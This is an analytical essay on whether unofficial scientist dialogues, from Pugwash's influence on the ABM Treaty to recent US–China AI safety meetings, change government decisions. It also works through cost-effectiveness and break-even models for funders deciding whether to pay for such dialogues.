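The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two sites for missiles that shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. One site could protect the capital and the other a base for long-range missiles. In 1974 the governments cut the limit to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

In the early 1960s, American scientists developed two arguments for countries agreeing not to defend their cities against nuclear attack. The first is that defences speed up the arms race. Suppose two rivals have 500 warheads each, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. The other can restore the balance by building 100 more, probably for less than the defence cost. The second argument is that defences make a crisis more dangerous. If the rival launched all 500 of its original warheads, 400 would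 still land. But if the defended country struck first and destroyed all but 80 of them, its defence could stop all 80. In a crisis, each side therefore has a reason to attack before the other does.

Evangelista, whose study of Soviet scientists Ruhl draws on, argues in *Unarmed Forces* that Pugwash carried this argument to the Soviet leadership. The best evidence concerns the head of the Soviet delegation, who seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who met him before and after thought these meetings had won him over. Both had an interest in believing that persuasion worked, but few other people were in a position to notice the change.

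The Americans probably needed repeated conversations, not just a single conference, and they could have them because Pugwash had already introduced the two groups. In 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunities to discuss nuclear strategy. A Soviet scientist could read American journals, but those mostly discussed missile defence in terms of American interests. In person, an American could explain why limits on missile defence would also be good for the Soviet Union, and answer objections.

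It is harder to show that the argument went from the scientists to the politicians. Soviet participants had personal and institutional links to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to the small group that decided arms control policy. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their disagreement caught the leadership's attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. Evangelista also suggests that a participant who worked for the KGB could have reported directly to the leadership. All of this shows that the argument could have reached Soviet leaders, but there is very little direct evidence of a scientist making the case to one of them. In such a secretive system, though, few records of such a conversation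 would survive.

Soviet leaders eventually used the American scientists' argument, in public and in private talks with the United States. Evangelista takes this as a sign that the argument had reached them. But the leaders may have used it because they knew Americans liked it, and they could have learned it from American officials before or during the negotiations.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the ABM Treaty. Brezhnev and his prime minister wanted an arms control success that would improve relations with Washington. Soviet missile defence projects had gone badly, so limiting them may have seemed a small sacrifice. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues more broadly that successful arms agreements have served several purposes at once. People who wanted fewer weapons, people who wanted a more stable balance and people who wanted an advantage over the other side could all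 find something they liked in the treaty. If so, the Soviet leaders did not have to accept the scientists' view of nuclear strategy in order to sign.

Evangelista replies that none of the other motives was decisive. Whether he is right depends on how much hope Soviet leaders still had for missile defence. If they had concluded that it would never work, they could have signed without hearing from the scientists. If they were still optimistic, the desire for better relations probably wasn't enough to make them give it up, and the scientists' argument could have been decisive. The surviving evidence doesn't show which they believed. Pugwash probably made Soviet leaders more receptive to the treaty, but it is much less certain that they would have refused it otherwise.

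The treaty itself may have reduced the danger of war only a little. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full-scale attack. The treaty mattered more as part of the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, which made later talks easier.

Supporters of dialogues also credit Pugwash with influencing Mikhail Gorbachev. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* quotes an Urban Institute review as saying that Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, a leading figure in Pugwash, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. A leader's own account of what changed his mind is better evidence than a participant's, although Gorbachev may have said this to Rotblat partly out of courtesy. The Urban Institute's review also claims that Gorbachev would probably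 not have been such a transformative leader without the antinuclear movement, but that movement was far bigger than Pugwash.

Evangelista writes that the Soviet state kept even basic figures on the military balance so secret that moderates depended on foreign contacts for them. He adds that reformers still relied on Western colleagues for information and ideas under Gorbachev, when open debate became possible. Such information can help people who already want a policy to argue for it at home, even if it persuades nobody at the meeting.

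### Pugwash is a best case

Funders study Pugwash because it is famous, and it is famous partly because people think it succeeded. It is therefore useful for judging how much good a dialogue can do, but a poor guide to what the average dialogue does. A donor might pay for twenty dialogues if one of them helped produce a major treaty, but that one success would be a bad reason to give if it took a thousand dialogues to get it. Nobody has a complete list of dialogues from which to calculate the rate.

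Organisers of peace talks have a lot of experience with the same problem. Inclusive Peace's *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2023) describes some effective transfers from unofficial to official talks, but calls the concept of transfer ambiguous and hard to put into practice. It also reports that the process can leave practitioners frustrated and pessimistic. Their pessimism carries more weight than a sceptic's because they work on peace processes for a living.

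The evidence for other claimed successes has the same gaps as the evidence for Pugwash. Founders Pledge lists the unofficial US–Iran talks that preceded the 2015 nuclear agreement and the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman's meetings of Israelis and Palestinians, which many observers credit with preparing the Oslo Accords. Kelman's meetings at least had a visible way to influence official talks, because many participants later became official negotiators. But Ruhl warns that self-promotion makes some of these claims difficult to evaluate.

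Ruhl treats a story about Henry Kissinger with similar caution. Kissinger attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, and in 1967 a Czech participant with links to intelligence told him in Prague that the Soviets feared an American rapprochement with China. Two years later Kissinger was national security adviser, and he later helped arrange one. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks Pugwash helped give him the idea. Ruhl thinks Kissinger could easily have reached it through his knowledge of European history, or that any adviser would have seen the opportunity once Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. So even a contact who told a future decision-maker the right thing at the right time may have made no difference.

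### What a study of mediation can show

Earlier studies of unofficial diplomacy had mostly been qualitative. In *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, Böhmelt (2010) built a theoretical model of why some mediation works better and tested it statistically on many third-party interventions in conflicts. Official mediation tended to be the most effective type, because official mediators have more leverage and resources, but official and unofficial efforts combined could do better than either alone. Founders Pledge puts this advantage at a factor of 1.2 over official efforts alone.

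That is a modest improvement. If official mediation succeeded in 40 out of 100 conflicts, a factor of 1.2 would raise that number to 48 if the figure compares success rates, or to about 44 if it compares odds.

Conflicts that attract mediators differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison of mediated conflicts could mislead. Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model to deal with this. In its standard form, the model has two equations:

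mediation takes place if Zγ + u > 0

result of mediation = Xβ + e

Z stands for things that make mediation more likely, and X for things that affect how well it goes, including who mediates. The terms u and e cover everything the researcher couldn't measure. If the enemies in some conflicts are secretly tired of fighting, they will be more willing to accept a mediator and more likely to reach a settlement, so u and e will be correlated. The model estimates this correlation and adjusts the second equation for it.

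The correction adjusts for which conflicts get mediated at all, but it doesn't by itself account for why some mediated conflicts attracted both official and unofficial mediators while others attracted only officials. Suppose mediation succeeds in 60 per cent of easy disputes and 30 per cent of hard ones, whoever does it. If officials working alone take equal numbers of each, they succeed 45 per cent of the time. If unofficial mediators prefer easy disputes, so that these make up 80 per cent of the combined efforts, those efforts succeed 54 per cent of the time. That is 1.2 times as often, even though the unofficial mediators have added nothing.

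This is one reason Ruhl treats the study as weak evidence. He adds that parties who badly want a settlement may invite more people to help.

Even if the finding were completely reliable, it would be hard to apply to AI. A mediator is a third party who helps two sides end a conflict, but American and Chinese scientists discussing AI usually have no mediator and no war to end. Success for them might be a testing rule or a delayed product. Böhmelt's result about leverage is probably more relevant, because professors have very little leverage. It suggests that a dialogue is more likely to matter as a supplement to official talks than as a replacement.

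### The war scare of 2020

In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea as an "October surprise" before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly called his Chinese counterpart and promised to call ahead of any attack.

Founders Pledge adds an unofficial step to this story. A former American policymaker who worked at the Defense Department at the time told Ruhl that Chinese officials had first raised their fear through track 2 and track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The message then moved up through the Pentagon to its leaders, who used an official telephone link to reassure Beijing. If this account is right, the dialogues contributed to that decision at a dangerous moment.

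The evidence for the unofficial step comes from one unnamed person. Milley told the Senate in 2021 that intelligence about Chinese fears had prompted his calls. The two accounts are compatible, since an official who hears something alarming from a dialogue participant may well pass it to intelligence analysts. But if the Pentagon already knew about those fears from other sources, Milley would probably have made the call anyway.

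The episode also supports only one use of dialogues, carrying messages that a government wants to send. That is a good reason to keep former officials and security specialists in touch. The episode is weak evidence about whether a scientists' statement can change how a government regulates technology.

### What governments have done with the AI statements

Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have included five meetings, several sessions with senior Chinese officials and a series of joint statements. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, claims that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference for policies and regulations.

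Public confirmation would be fairly easy to recognise. For example, an official who had no part in the dialogues could say where an idea came from, or a draft rule could borrow a statement's distinctive wording. Zhang offers no such example, and neither do the published accounts by FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum, though both organisations would have good reason to publicise one. Zhang may know of private conversations that he can't repeat, but outsiders can't judge how much the statements mattered until someone names a policy they influenced.

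According to Sheehan, China's system of AI testing and standards began in about 2022, a year before the first dialogue at Ditchley. So the dialogues can't have caused China to start regulating AI, although they could have affected what it added later, such as any attention to systems that escape human control.

Some later government positions resemble the statements. In Venice in 2024, the scientists called on states to commit to reporting AI incidents, and in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments proposed a system for notifying each other of such incidents. In London in April 2026, the scientists warned about cyberattacks by non-state actors, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the new official talks would aim to keep such actors from getting powerful models.

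Neither resemblance is strong evidence of influence. Warning a rival about dangerous accidents is an old idea from nuclear diplomacy, and an official could have borrowed it from there. Mythos, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public, also gave governments a more obvious reason to worry about cyberattacks in 2026. News of the model could have alarmed the scientists and the Treasury separately. To show that the London statement mattered, somebody would have to find an official who changed the agenda after reading it or hearing from a signatory.

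There is even less evidence about companies. People from ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Anthropic have signed statements, but signatures are also outputs. An outcome would be a company running a new test, delaying a release or turning down a project because of something its staff learned at a dialogue. The organisers' accounts report no such decision. At an unofficial US–China meeting on AI in Singapore, Anthropic refused to give China access to Mythos. This is the best-documented company decision at such a meeting, and it left the company's existing policy unchanged.

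Pugwash is a mixed guide to how much to expect from the AI dialogues, which are in some respects in a weaker position. Soviet scientists in 1957 had almost nowhere else to hear an American explain nuclear strategy, while a Chinese researcher today can read American safety papers on the day they appear and meet the people who wrote them at conferences. Participants would therefore learn much of what the dialogues teach about AI safety anyway, but it is harder to learn from a paper what each government is worried about and what it might accept.

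The head of the Soviet delegation also seems to have changed his mind over several meetings within a year, whereas IDAIS has met five times in two and a half years. Eleven people signed each of the first three IDAIS statements, so the series has a small core of people who know one another well. They may talk between dialogues, but outsiders can't tell how often.

However, it may be too early to see results. Pugwash had met for six years before the test ban and fifteen before the ABM Treaty, and Evangelista's account of its influence came out in 1999. The first IDAIS meeting was only three years ago, and officials who took an idea from it would have little reason to say so while the talks continue. The lack of confirmed outcomes should lower a funder's confidence somewhat, but much less than it would for a programme whose results ought to be public by now.

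### The official US–China talks

The most important outcome anyone has claimed for unofficial dialogues is the official talks on AI between the US and China. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, meetings between Brookings and Tsinghua helped lay the groundwork for the first of these talks, held in Geneva in May 2024.

The claim is plausible because the two institutions had already worked for years on shared definitions that official negotiators could use. Founders Pledge, which funded the dialogue, says only that this common understanding of terms "may influence" the official talks. A member of either Geneva delegation could confirm the influence by saying which definitions or proposals came from the dialogue.

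There is also a simpler explanation for the Geneva meeting. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. By then ChatGPT had been public for a year and Britain had just held the first AI safety summit, so both leaders had their own reasons to discuss the subject. Brookings and Tsinghua may have made the meeting easier to prepare without being the reason for it. The case that IDAIS influenced the meeting is weaker. Its first meeting was about two weeks before the presidents met, and its second was in Beijing two months before Geneva, but that timing alone is no evidence of a connection.

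Even if unofficial dialogues helped bring about the Geneva meeting, its value depends on what followed. The two governments held no second official dialogue on AI in the next two years. A funder who counts the meeting itself as a success is still counting an output, though an official one, rather than a changed decision.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi did agree on something more specific, that people and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that rule for its own arsenal, so only China's agreement was new. Chinese participants in dialogues on AI and security may have helped to prepare it by explaining to their government why Americans cared about the issue. But American officials could have explained that themselves, and China gave up little by agreeing, since it had no evident wish to let AI control its nuclear weapons. As with the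 ABM Treaty, leaders may have accepted the idea because they saw little to lose.

The talks restarted under Donald Trump, who agreed with Xi in Beijing in 2026 to set up an official dialogue on AI. In September the two governments proposed the notification system. By then, unofficial dialogues had better channels to American officials than they had before Geneva, including the forum at the National Academies that Founders Pledge had paid to set up.

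A route of this kind makes influence more likely, as the Soviet scientists' connections did. But there is no public account of an official getting the idea for the notification system from a dialogue, and Mythos had given both governments an urgent reason to talk. The system is also still a proposal. It will have changed a decision when one government warns the other about an incident it would otherwise have kept quiet, and the other acts on the warning.

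## What a dialogue costs and what the money could buy elsewhere

Founders Pledge estimates that a dialogue usually costs $100,000 to $300,000 a session. Christian Ruhl lists the main expenses as hotel and conference rooms for about a week, and briefings before and after the meeting. Several grants that Founders Pledge made or advised on are near the bottom of that range. Carnegie China and Brookings each received $100,000 for US–China dialogues, and INHR and a Chinese partner received €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks. But a grant may cover only part of a dialogue's cost, so these amounts don't confirm the full price.

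### Business class and the hotel bar

Ruhl argues that "cheaper dialogues are not necessarily more cost-effective", and defends paying for business-class or even first-class flights, good hotels, fees for participants and, where culturally appropriate, subsidised alcohol. He reasons that eminent guests may decline a trip that involves a long economy flight, or may take good arrangements as a sign of respect. And if the frankest talk happens at the bar, these extras may matter more than the official sessions.

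That is true, but it doesn't show that expensive dialogues are better value. Ruhl's evidence comes largely from organisers and participants, who benefit from the spending. Suppose better flights cost an extra $4,000 for each of 25 guests, or $100,000 in all. If 22 of the guests would have come anyway, the organiser has paid about $33,000 for each of the other three. That is good value if one of the three can telephone a minister, but not if they are merely famous. A funder could ask the organiser which people declined earlier invitations and why.

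### From one session to a whole organisation

The price of a session leaves out most of the year's work, which includes finding a host, persuading the guests to come, negotiating the wording of the statement and taking it to officials afterwards. An organisation's tax returns would normally show what this work costs, but much of the Safe AI Forum's early spending is in FAR.AI's accounts because the forum didn't complete its split from FAR.AI until 2025.

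The known grants come to about $2.7 million over the three years since the first dialogue. That is roughly $900,000 a year if the forum has spent all of it and had no other income, though neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. At Founders Pledge's prices, five sessions would have cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million, or 19 to 56 per cent of the known grants. The rest presumably paid for staff, research and workshops, or has not been spent.

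The right cost figure depends on whether the forum would survive without the grant. If it would, one more dialogue costs roughly the price of a session. If it would close, the donor is paying for a year of the organisation and should count everything it does that year as the benefit. The Packard Foundation's $300,000 for 2025 could have covered the direct costs of that year's only dialogue, in Shanghai, even at the top of Founders Pledge's range. It could not have paid for the whole forum if the $900,000 estimate is close to right.

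### What a researcher or a policy expert costs

Public pay figures for the alternatives are patchy. Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists salaries of $192,000 for a research engineer and $213,000 for the policy lead, from one San Francisco non-profit's 2024 tax filing. The site is unofficial and gives the charity's total expenses as $0, which can't be right, so its figures need some caution. The salaries are probably also higher than usual for the field, because American charities itemise pay only for their leaders and best-paid staff. Employers also pay for insurance, an office and computing. If these add 30 per cent, the engineer costs about $250,000 a year and the policy lead about $277,000.

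Research grants suggest similar prices. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $230,000 for research led by David Lorell and $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth. The fund had already awarded James Payor $210,000 in advance for his research, and he was due that amount even though its evaluators then recommended slightly less. The fund doesn't say how long these grants should last or whether they also pay for assistants.

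| What the money buys | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One session of a dialogue | $100,000–$300,000 | Founders Pledge |
| A research engineer's pay for a year | $192,000 | Lucido Data |
| A policy lead's pay for a year | $213,000 | Lucido Data |
| Research led by one named person | $210,000–$258,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| General support for a university lab (Angelina Wang's, at Cornell) | $170,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
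| General support for a policy think tank (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) | $572,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

A $200,000 session costs about as much as employing one experienced person for most of a year. Ruhl says this compares favourably with the price of advocacy through research projects, roundtables and newspaper articles, which try to reach the same people less directly, but he gives no prices for the advocacy. A policy lead in Washington could brief officials dozens of times in a year, though only in one country. So a dialogue isn't especially cheap per conversation, and the case for funding one has to depend on which people it brings together.

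Matching offers can make the alternatives cheaper for a particular donor. Jaan Tallinn promised to match up to $428,000 in outside donations made until September 30, 2026 to METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. A donor who gave METR $200,000 could direct another $200,000 of Tallinn's money there. The match doubles the value of the gift only if Tallinn would otherwise have left the money unspent, and it adds nothing if he would have given the money to an equally good laboratory.

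### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows what a donor has to believe in order to prefer a dialogue. Suppose a $200,000 session competes with research or advocacy that does 1 unit of good per $100,000, so paying for the session means giving up 2 units. A successful session, which changes an important government decision, does 200 units of good. A harmful one, which might derail official negotiations, does 50 units of damage, and the chance of this is 0.2 per cent. If p is the chance of success, the session is the better choice when:

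200p − (0.002 × 50) > 2

p > (2 + 0.1) / 200 = 0.0105

The session needs more than a 1.05 per cent chance of success, or about 1 in 95. If harm has a 2 per cent chance, the expected damage rises from 0.1 units to 1, and the session needs a 1.5 per cent chance of success. Other changes to the example matter more:

| Change to the example | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05% |
| The session costs $100,000 | 0.55% |
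| The session costs $500,000 once staff are included | 2.55% |
| Harm has a 2% chance | 1.5% |
| Success is worth 2,000 units | 0.105% |
| Success is worth 20 units | 10.5% |

Cost is the only one of these inputs that anyone can measure, but the amount of good a changed decision would do matters more. Raising the session's cost from $100,000 to $500,000 multiplies the required chance by less than five. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much good a changed decision would do, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the decision would reduce the danger.

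The value of the alternative is just as uncertain. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap on a sycophancy benchmark their automated researchers closed, but nobody knows how to convert that into an estimate of catastrophes prevented.

Past meetings provide very little evidence about the chance of success. None of the five IDAIS meetings has produced a confirmed change in a government's decision. But a series with exactly the break-even chance of 1.05 per cent per meeting would have no success in its first five meetings about 95 per cent of the time, so its record would usually look the same as that of a worthless series. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance was below break-even, a researcher would need to observe 284 meetings in a row without a success, and be sure of noticing any success. The chance of harm is even harder to estimate, because an offended official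 may simply stop returning calls.

Pugwash offers a very rough check. If it had a large effect on world politics once or twice in 69 years, and held about one conference a year, then between 1.4 and 2.9 per cent of its conferences succeeded. Counting its smaller meetings would lower that rate. So the most celebrated series exceeds the threshold in the example only narrowly, and a typical series would presumably do worse. A donor could still justify funding dialogues by believing that success in AI would be worth much more than 200 units. That may well be true, but nobody has learned it from past dialogues.

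### Founders Pledge's own estimate

Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, by Stephen Clare, estimates how cost-effective it is to reduce tension between the most powerful countries, so that donors can compare this with other causes.

Clare began with the chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War, or worse, in the next hundred years. He used three models:

- The historical rate is about two major wars a century.
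- A war of some size breaks out about every two years, and its deaths follow a Pareto distribution, in which most wars are small but the worst kill thousands of times more people than the average.
- The risk has been considerably lower since 1945 than it was before.

He weighted the models by how convincing he found them and got a chance of about one in three. The result depends heavily on the weights. If major wars arrive at random at the historical rate, the chance of at least one in a century is 86 per cent. To get an average of one in three, he must have given that model at most 39 per cent of the weight, and less if the other two models' estimates were above zero.

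Clare then traced five routes from rivalry to a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation: a failure to cooperate against some other danger, a disaster with new technology, nuclear war, a lasting totalitarian regime, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive the next disaster. He estimated how likely each step on each route was and calibrated the model against the few other estimates of such risks. In his model, most of the risk came from failed cooperation and new technologies such as advanced AI, both of which can cause a catastrophe without any fighting. This is a reason to prefer dialogues about AI to dialogues about borders. But his estimates for each step are subjective, and because he fitted the model to other people's guesses, it can't serve as an independent check on them.

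To compare grants, Clare weighted the possible outcomes of each, good and bad, by their probability, as in the break-even example. He warned that work in this field often has large downside risks and favoured projects that keep them small. He also looked at where other donors' money went, and found that nuclear issues were better funded than new technologies. Track 2 diplomacy seemed "highly neglected", and he called it a highly promising use of money.

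The executive summary states that conclusion without giving a figure for the benefit per dollar. The conclusion also doesn't show that a donor should choose a dialogue over a safety laboratory, since Clare listed more robust comparisons with other long-term causes, such as biosecurity, as work still to be done. "Neglected" describes the field at the time, and philanthropic donors have since paid for several AI dialogues, including all five IDAIS meetings.

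### How Tallinn's evaluators compared the next dollar

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the only funder of the Safe AI Forum that publishes a direct comparison with other grants. Its S-Process (short for "simulation process") relies on the curves that its evaluators, the Recommenders, draw for each applicant. In the version that the fund used in earlier rounds, a Recommender sets the value of the first dollar and the point at which more money would be useless, and can bend the line between them. With a straight line, the value of the next dollar after an organisation has received x is:

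a × (1 − x/b)

Here a is the value of the first dollar and b is the point at which more money becomes useless. The software hands out the budget in steps of $1,000. At each step, a Recommender's money goes to the organisation where the next $1,000 would do the most good by that Recommender's estimate. The software then recalculates the values and repeats until the budget is gone.

Suppose a Recommender values the first dollar to a dialogue at 10 and thinks the dialogue could use at most $600,000. The Recommender values the first dollar to a laboratory at 8, but thinks the laboratory could use $4 million. With a budget of $1 million, the software would allocate $214,000 to the dialogue and $786,000 to the laboratory, at which point the next dollar is worth the same in both places. With $4 million, the dialogue would get $536,000 and the laboratory $3,464,000. Although its first dollar is valued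 more highly, the dialogue would get an average of 21 cents per dollar of the first million and 11 cents per dollar of the next $3 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to have treated the Safe AI Forum in much this way in its 2024 round. It recommended $580,000 for the forum, the sixth-largest of 80 listed grants and about 3 per cent of the total. That was more than twice what it recommended for METR ($204,000), the Alignment Research Center ($197,000) or Apollo Research ($251,000), a laboratory that tests whether models deceive their users. At least some evaluators evidently thought the forum was as good a use of money as well-known technical groups.

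The Survival and Flourishing Fund then simulated how its evaluators would have allocated an extra $5 million or $10 million, and reported the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). With the extra $10 million, each of the five organisations that had received more than the forum would have gained between $290,000 and $640,000. MATS would have gained $440,000.

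The Safe AI Forum isn't on the list. FAR.AI, which handled the forum's money at the time, has one entry, but it appears to be for FAR.AI's own work. The fund listed every organisation that would have gained at least $100,000, or at least 10 per cent of what it had asked for. Unless the fund left the forum out for some other reason, its evaluators would have given the forum less than $100,000 of the next $10 million.

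This is the best public evidence about the marginal return on an AI dialogue, and it suggests that the return fell steeply after about half a million dollars. That doesn't show that the evaluators had doubts about dialogues. The forum may have asked for about $600,000 and received nearly all of it, leaving little to fund, or the evaluators may have known about the other $500,000 that Tallinn gave IDAIS that year. The amount requested also affects the result directly. If the dialogue in the example persuaded the Recommender that it could use $1.2 million instead of $600,000, its share of the first million would rise from $214,000 to $387,000, with no change in the value of its first dollar.

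The figures are also two years old. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round and announce the results in autumn. A large new grant to the forum would suggest that evaluators now see more ways for it to use money well.

### The same guests at every table

Returns could fall partly because organisers compete for the same leading Chinese experts. If an expert has already explained China's testing rules to one American delegation, a second can learn them more cheaply by reading the first delegation's notes.

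The experts' time is also a cost, although it doesn't appear in anyone's budget. Suppose 25 scientists each spend five working days on a dialogue, including travel and preparation, for a total of 1,000 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that time is worth $150,000, which would raise the required chance of success in the break-even example from 1.05 to 1.8 per cent. The actual cost depends on what each guest gives up. An hour of Yoshua Bengio's time is surely worth more than $150, because he could spend it on research or on advising a government, though he might also have spent it at another conference.

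Returns may rise before they fall, however, because a new group needs time before it can solve problems together. The third or fourth meeting could therefore be worth more than the first, and a donor who pays for only one may be funding the least useful meeting. But this doesn't justify starting another group with the same guests.

Some duplication is useful because it lets analysts compare claims from different dialogues and protects against the collapse of any one series. Ruhl leaves open how many dialogues there should be and how to balance useful redundancy against waste. Founders Pledge's estimate that philanthropy spends $1 million to $4 million a year on unofficial diplomacy involving the United States doesn't settle the question either. At $100,000 to $300,000 a session, that would pay for 3 to 40 sessions a year across all subjects, from nuclear weapons to pandemics.

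Founders Pledge funded the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, the Washington forum for dialogue organisers, to reduce the waste. Founders Pledge says the National Academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control hosts it. Congress chartered the Academies as an advisory body, and Founders Pledge chose them partly because they work with both Democratic and Republican administrations.

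The Conclave could make each dialogue grant more useful. An organiser planning a session on AI and biology can find out that another group held one last spring, and choose a different subject or different guests. Officials can hear about several dialogues in one afternoon and say which ideas they would consider, and organisers can tell them which ones the Chinese side has already rejected. Less duplication would raise the return on every later grant, so one coordinating forum may be worth more than one extra session. Founders Pledge doesn't say how much the Conclave cost, so outsiders can't compare the two.

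Organisers may not want to cooperate that fully. A famous Chinese scientist on the guest list helps attract funders, and few organisers will drop her just because a competitor invited her first. Funders have more power to change this because they also attend the Conclave and can decline to fund a session that repeats one they have already supported. The Conclave covers only American dialogues, so a Chinese expert could still receive overlapping invitations from Europe or Singapore.

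### If there isn't much time

Some spending may produce results too late, depending on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy or threaten humanity. If that happens within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may, a new dialogue looks like a poor choice. Even Pugwash had met for years before the treaties its supporters credit to it, and Ruhl's advice to fund dialogues for several years depends on having that long.

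The break-even example can show the size of the effect. Suppose that research produces results after two years, a new dialogue after five, and an established dialogue, whose members already know each other and some officials, after one. A benefit counts only if it comes before transformative AI does, but the expected harm stays at 0.1 units because a diplomatic blunder can happen at the first meeting. If transformative AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, a new dialogue has a 77 per cent chance of producing results in time. At 25 per cent a year, that falls to 24 per cent.

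| Yearly chance of transformative AI | New dialogue: chance of success needed | Established dialogue: chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

Short timelines make a new dialogue much harder to justify, but they slightly strengthen the case for an established one. The delays, like the rest of the example, are invented, and real projects within each category vary widely. Fundamental safety research can take even longer, and short timelines then count against it at least as heavily as against a new dialogue. But automated researchers can find a way to reduce a well-measured fault in two days. A campaign can succeed quickly if a government is already drafting the rules, but may take years if the legislature has just voted on the subject.

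The best use of a dialogue also depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it is twenty years away, it makes sense to train a generation of experts who understand both countries. If it is three years away, most of them will still be in junior jobs when the important decisions are made. It would then matter more to have people who can carry messages between governments and work out the technical details of an agreement at a few days' notice. A donor who expects powerful AI soon might therefore get more from setting aside $200,000 for an emergency meeting of an existing group than from paying for its next scheduled one.

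## How funders judge grants whose effects they cannot see

A donor who pays for a dialogue may never find out whether it worked. If a minister rewrites a testing rule because of something a scientist said over dinner, neither has much reason to tell the donor. *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015) says that much of what happens in unofficial dialogues is deliberately confidential. It also says that many dialogues matter as much for showing that a new approach is possible as for solving a particular problem. That kind of influence is even harder to trace than the influence of a specific proposal.

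These grants are hard to judge partly because of secrecy, but also because, as the record of past dialogues shows, cases are few, results are slow and other events influence the same officials. Most of the reports a funder receives also come from people who want the dialogue to look good. The organiser needs another grant, the participants would like another invitation, and the funder's own programme officer would like to have been right to recommend the grant.

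More cases would be of limited help to funders. The United States Institute of Peace has funded more than 100 dialogue projects, most of them meant to improve relationships between hostile groups. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review of the research for the institute, warns that some of the evidence is "dubious" and some is missing. It also cites a review which found that studies had concentrated on how dialogues affected the participants, but funders of AI dialogues mostly need to know how they affected officials who didn't attend.

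Stephen Del Rosso, a programme director at the Carnegie Corporation foundation in New York, thought track 2 diplomacy was important even though he called it "impervious to standard metrics of program evaluation" in an endorsement of Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*.

### How much to conclude from seeing nothing

A funder who counts only visible benefits will hardly ever pay for a dialogue, but will never stop paying if they always accept secrecy as an excuse for a lack of results. The more likely the funder was to notice a real effect, the more a lack of visible results should lower their confidence.

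Suppose a funder thinks there is a probability p that a dialogue is influencing governments. If it is, there is a probability v that the funder will see some sign of this within three years. If the funder sees nothing, the first probability should fall to:

p(1 − v) / (1 − pv)

Suppose a funder is 50 per cent confident that a dialogue works, and a working dialogue has a 20 per cent chance of showing a visible sign of success within three years. Three years without a sign lower the funder's confidence only to 44 per cent. If the funder hires someone to interview officials, and this raises the chance of detecting success to 60 per cent, finding nothing lowers the funder's confidence to 29 per cent. Unseen benefits therefore deserve some weight, but less the harder the funder has looked for them. The calculation assumes that a worthless dialogue never produces a convincing sign of success, which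 is optimistic when organisers write the reports.

### Accepting many failures for a few successes

Hits-based giving means funding projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few very large successes will make up for the rest. Holden Karnofsky made the case for it in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He would not prefer a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths over one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. He was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. His examples of past hits include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of research that led to the contraceptive pill.

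Much of his advice suits a funder of dialogues. He didn't require strong evidence in advance, because attempts to influence policy are hard to test. He didn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because he feared staff would then avoid good projects that were hard to explain to the public. Staff at Open Philanthropy therefore recommended grants in internal papers, which colleagues later adapted for publication. That may be one reason its public page on the Safe AI Forum is so short.

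The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the arithmetic but is more cautious. Coefficient suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favour less risky grants. It tries to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", and turns down projects if it isn't sure what success would look like. Its staff forecast each grant's chances and track the forecasts. Coefficient admits to disappointments. For example, it supported pandemic preparedness campaigns after COVID-19, but most of the proposed public funding never came.

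A dialogue can easily produce visible outputs, such as a published statement, but its outcomes are much harder to see. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the potential benefits of high-risk grants can more than make up for "the lack of learning and adjustment over time". That trade-off is worse for dialogues than for Karnofsky's examples. Everyone could see that the pill worked. Karnofsky also compares philanthropists to venture capitalists, but venture capitalists make money when a company succeeds, so they learn which of their bets were good. A funder of dialogues could receive the same kind of report from a valuable meeting and a worthless one, and renew the wrong grant.

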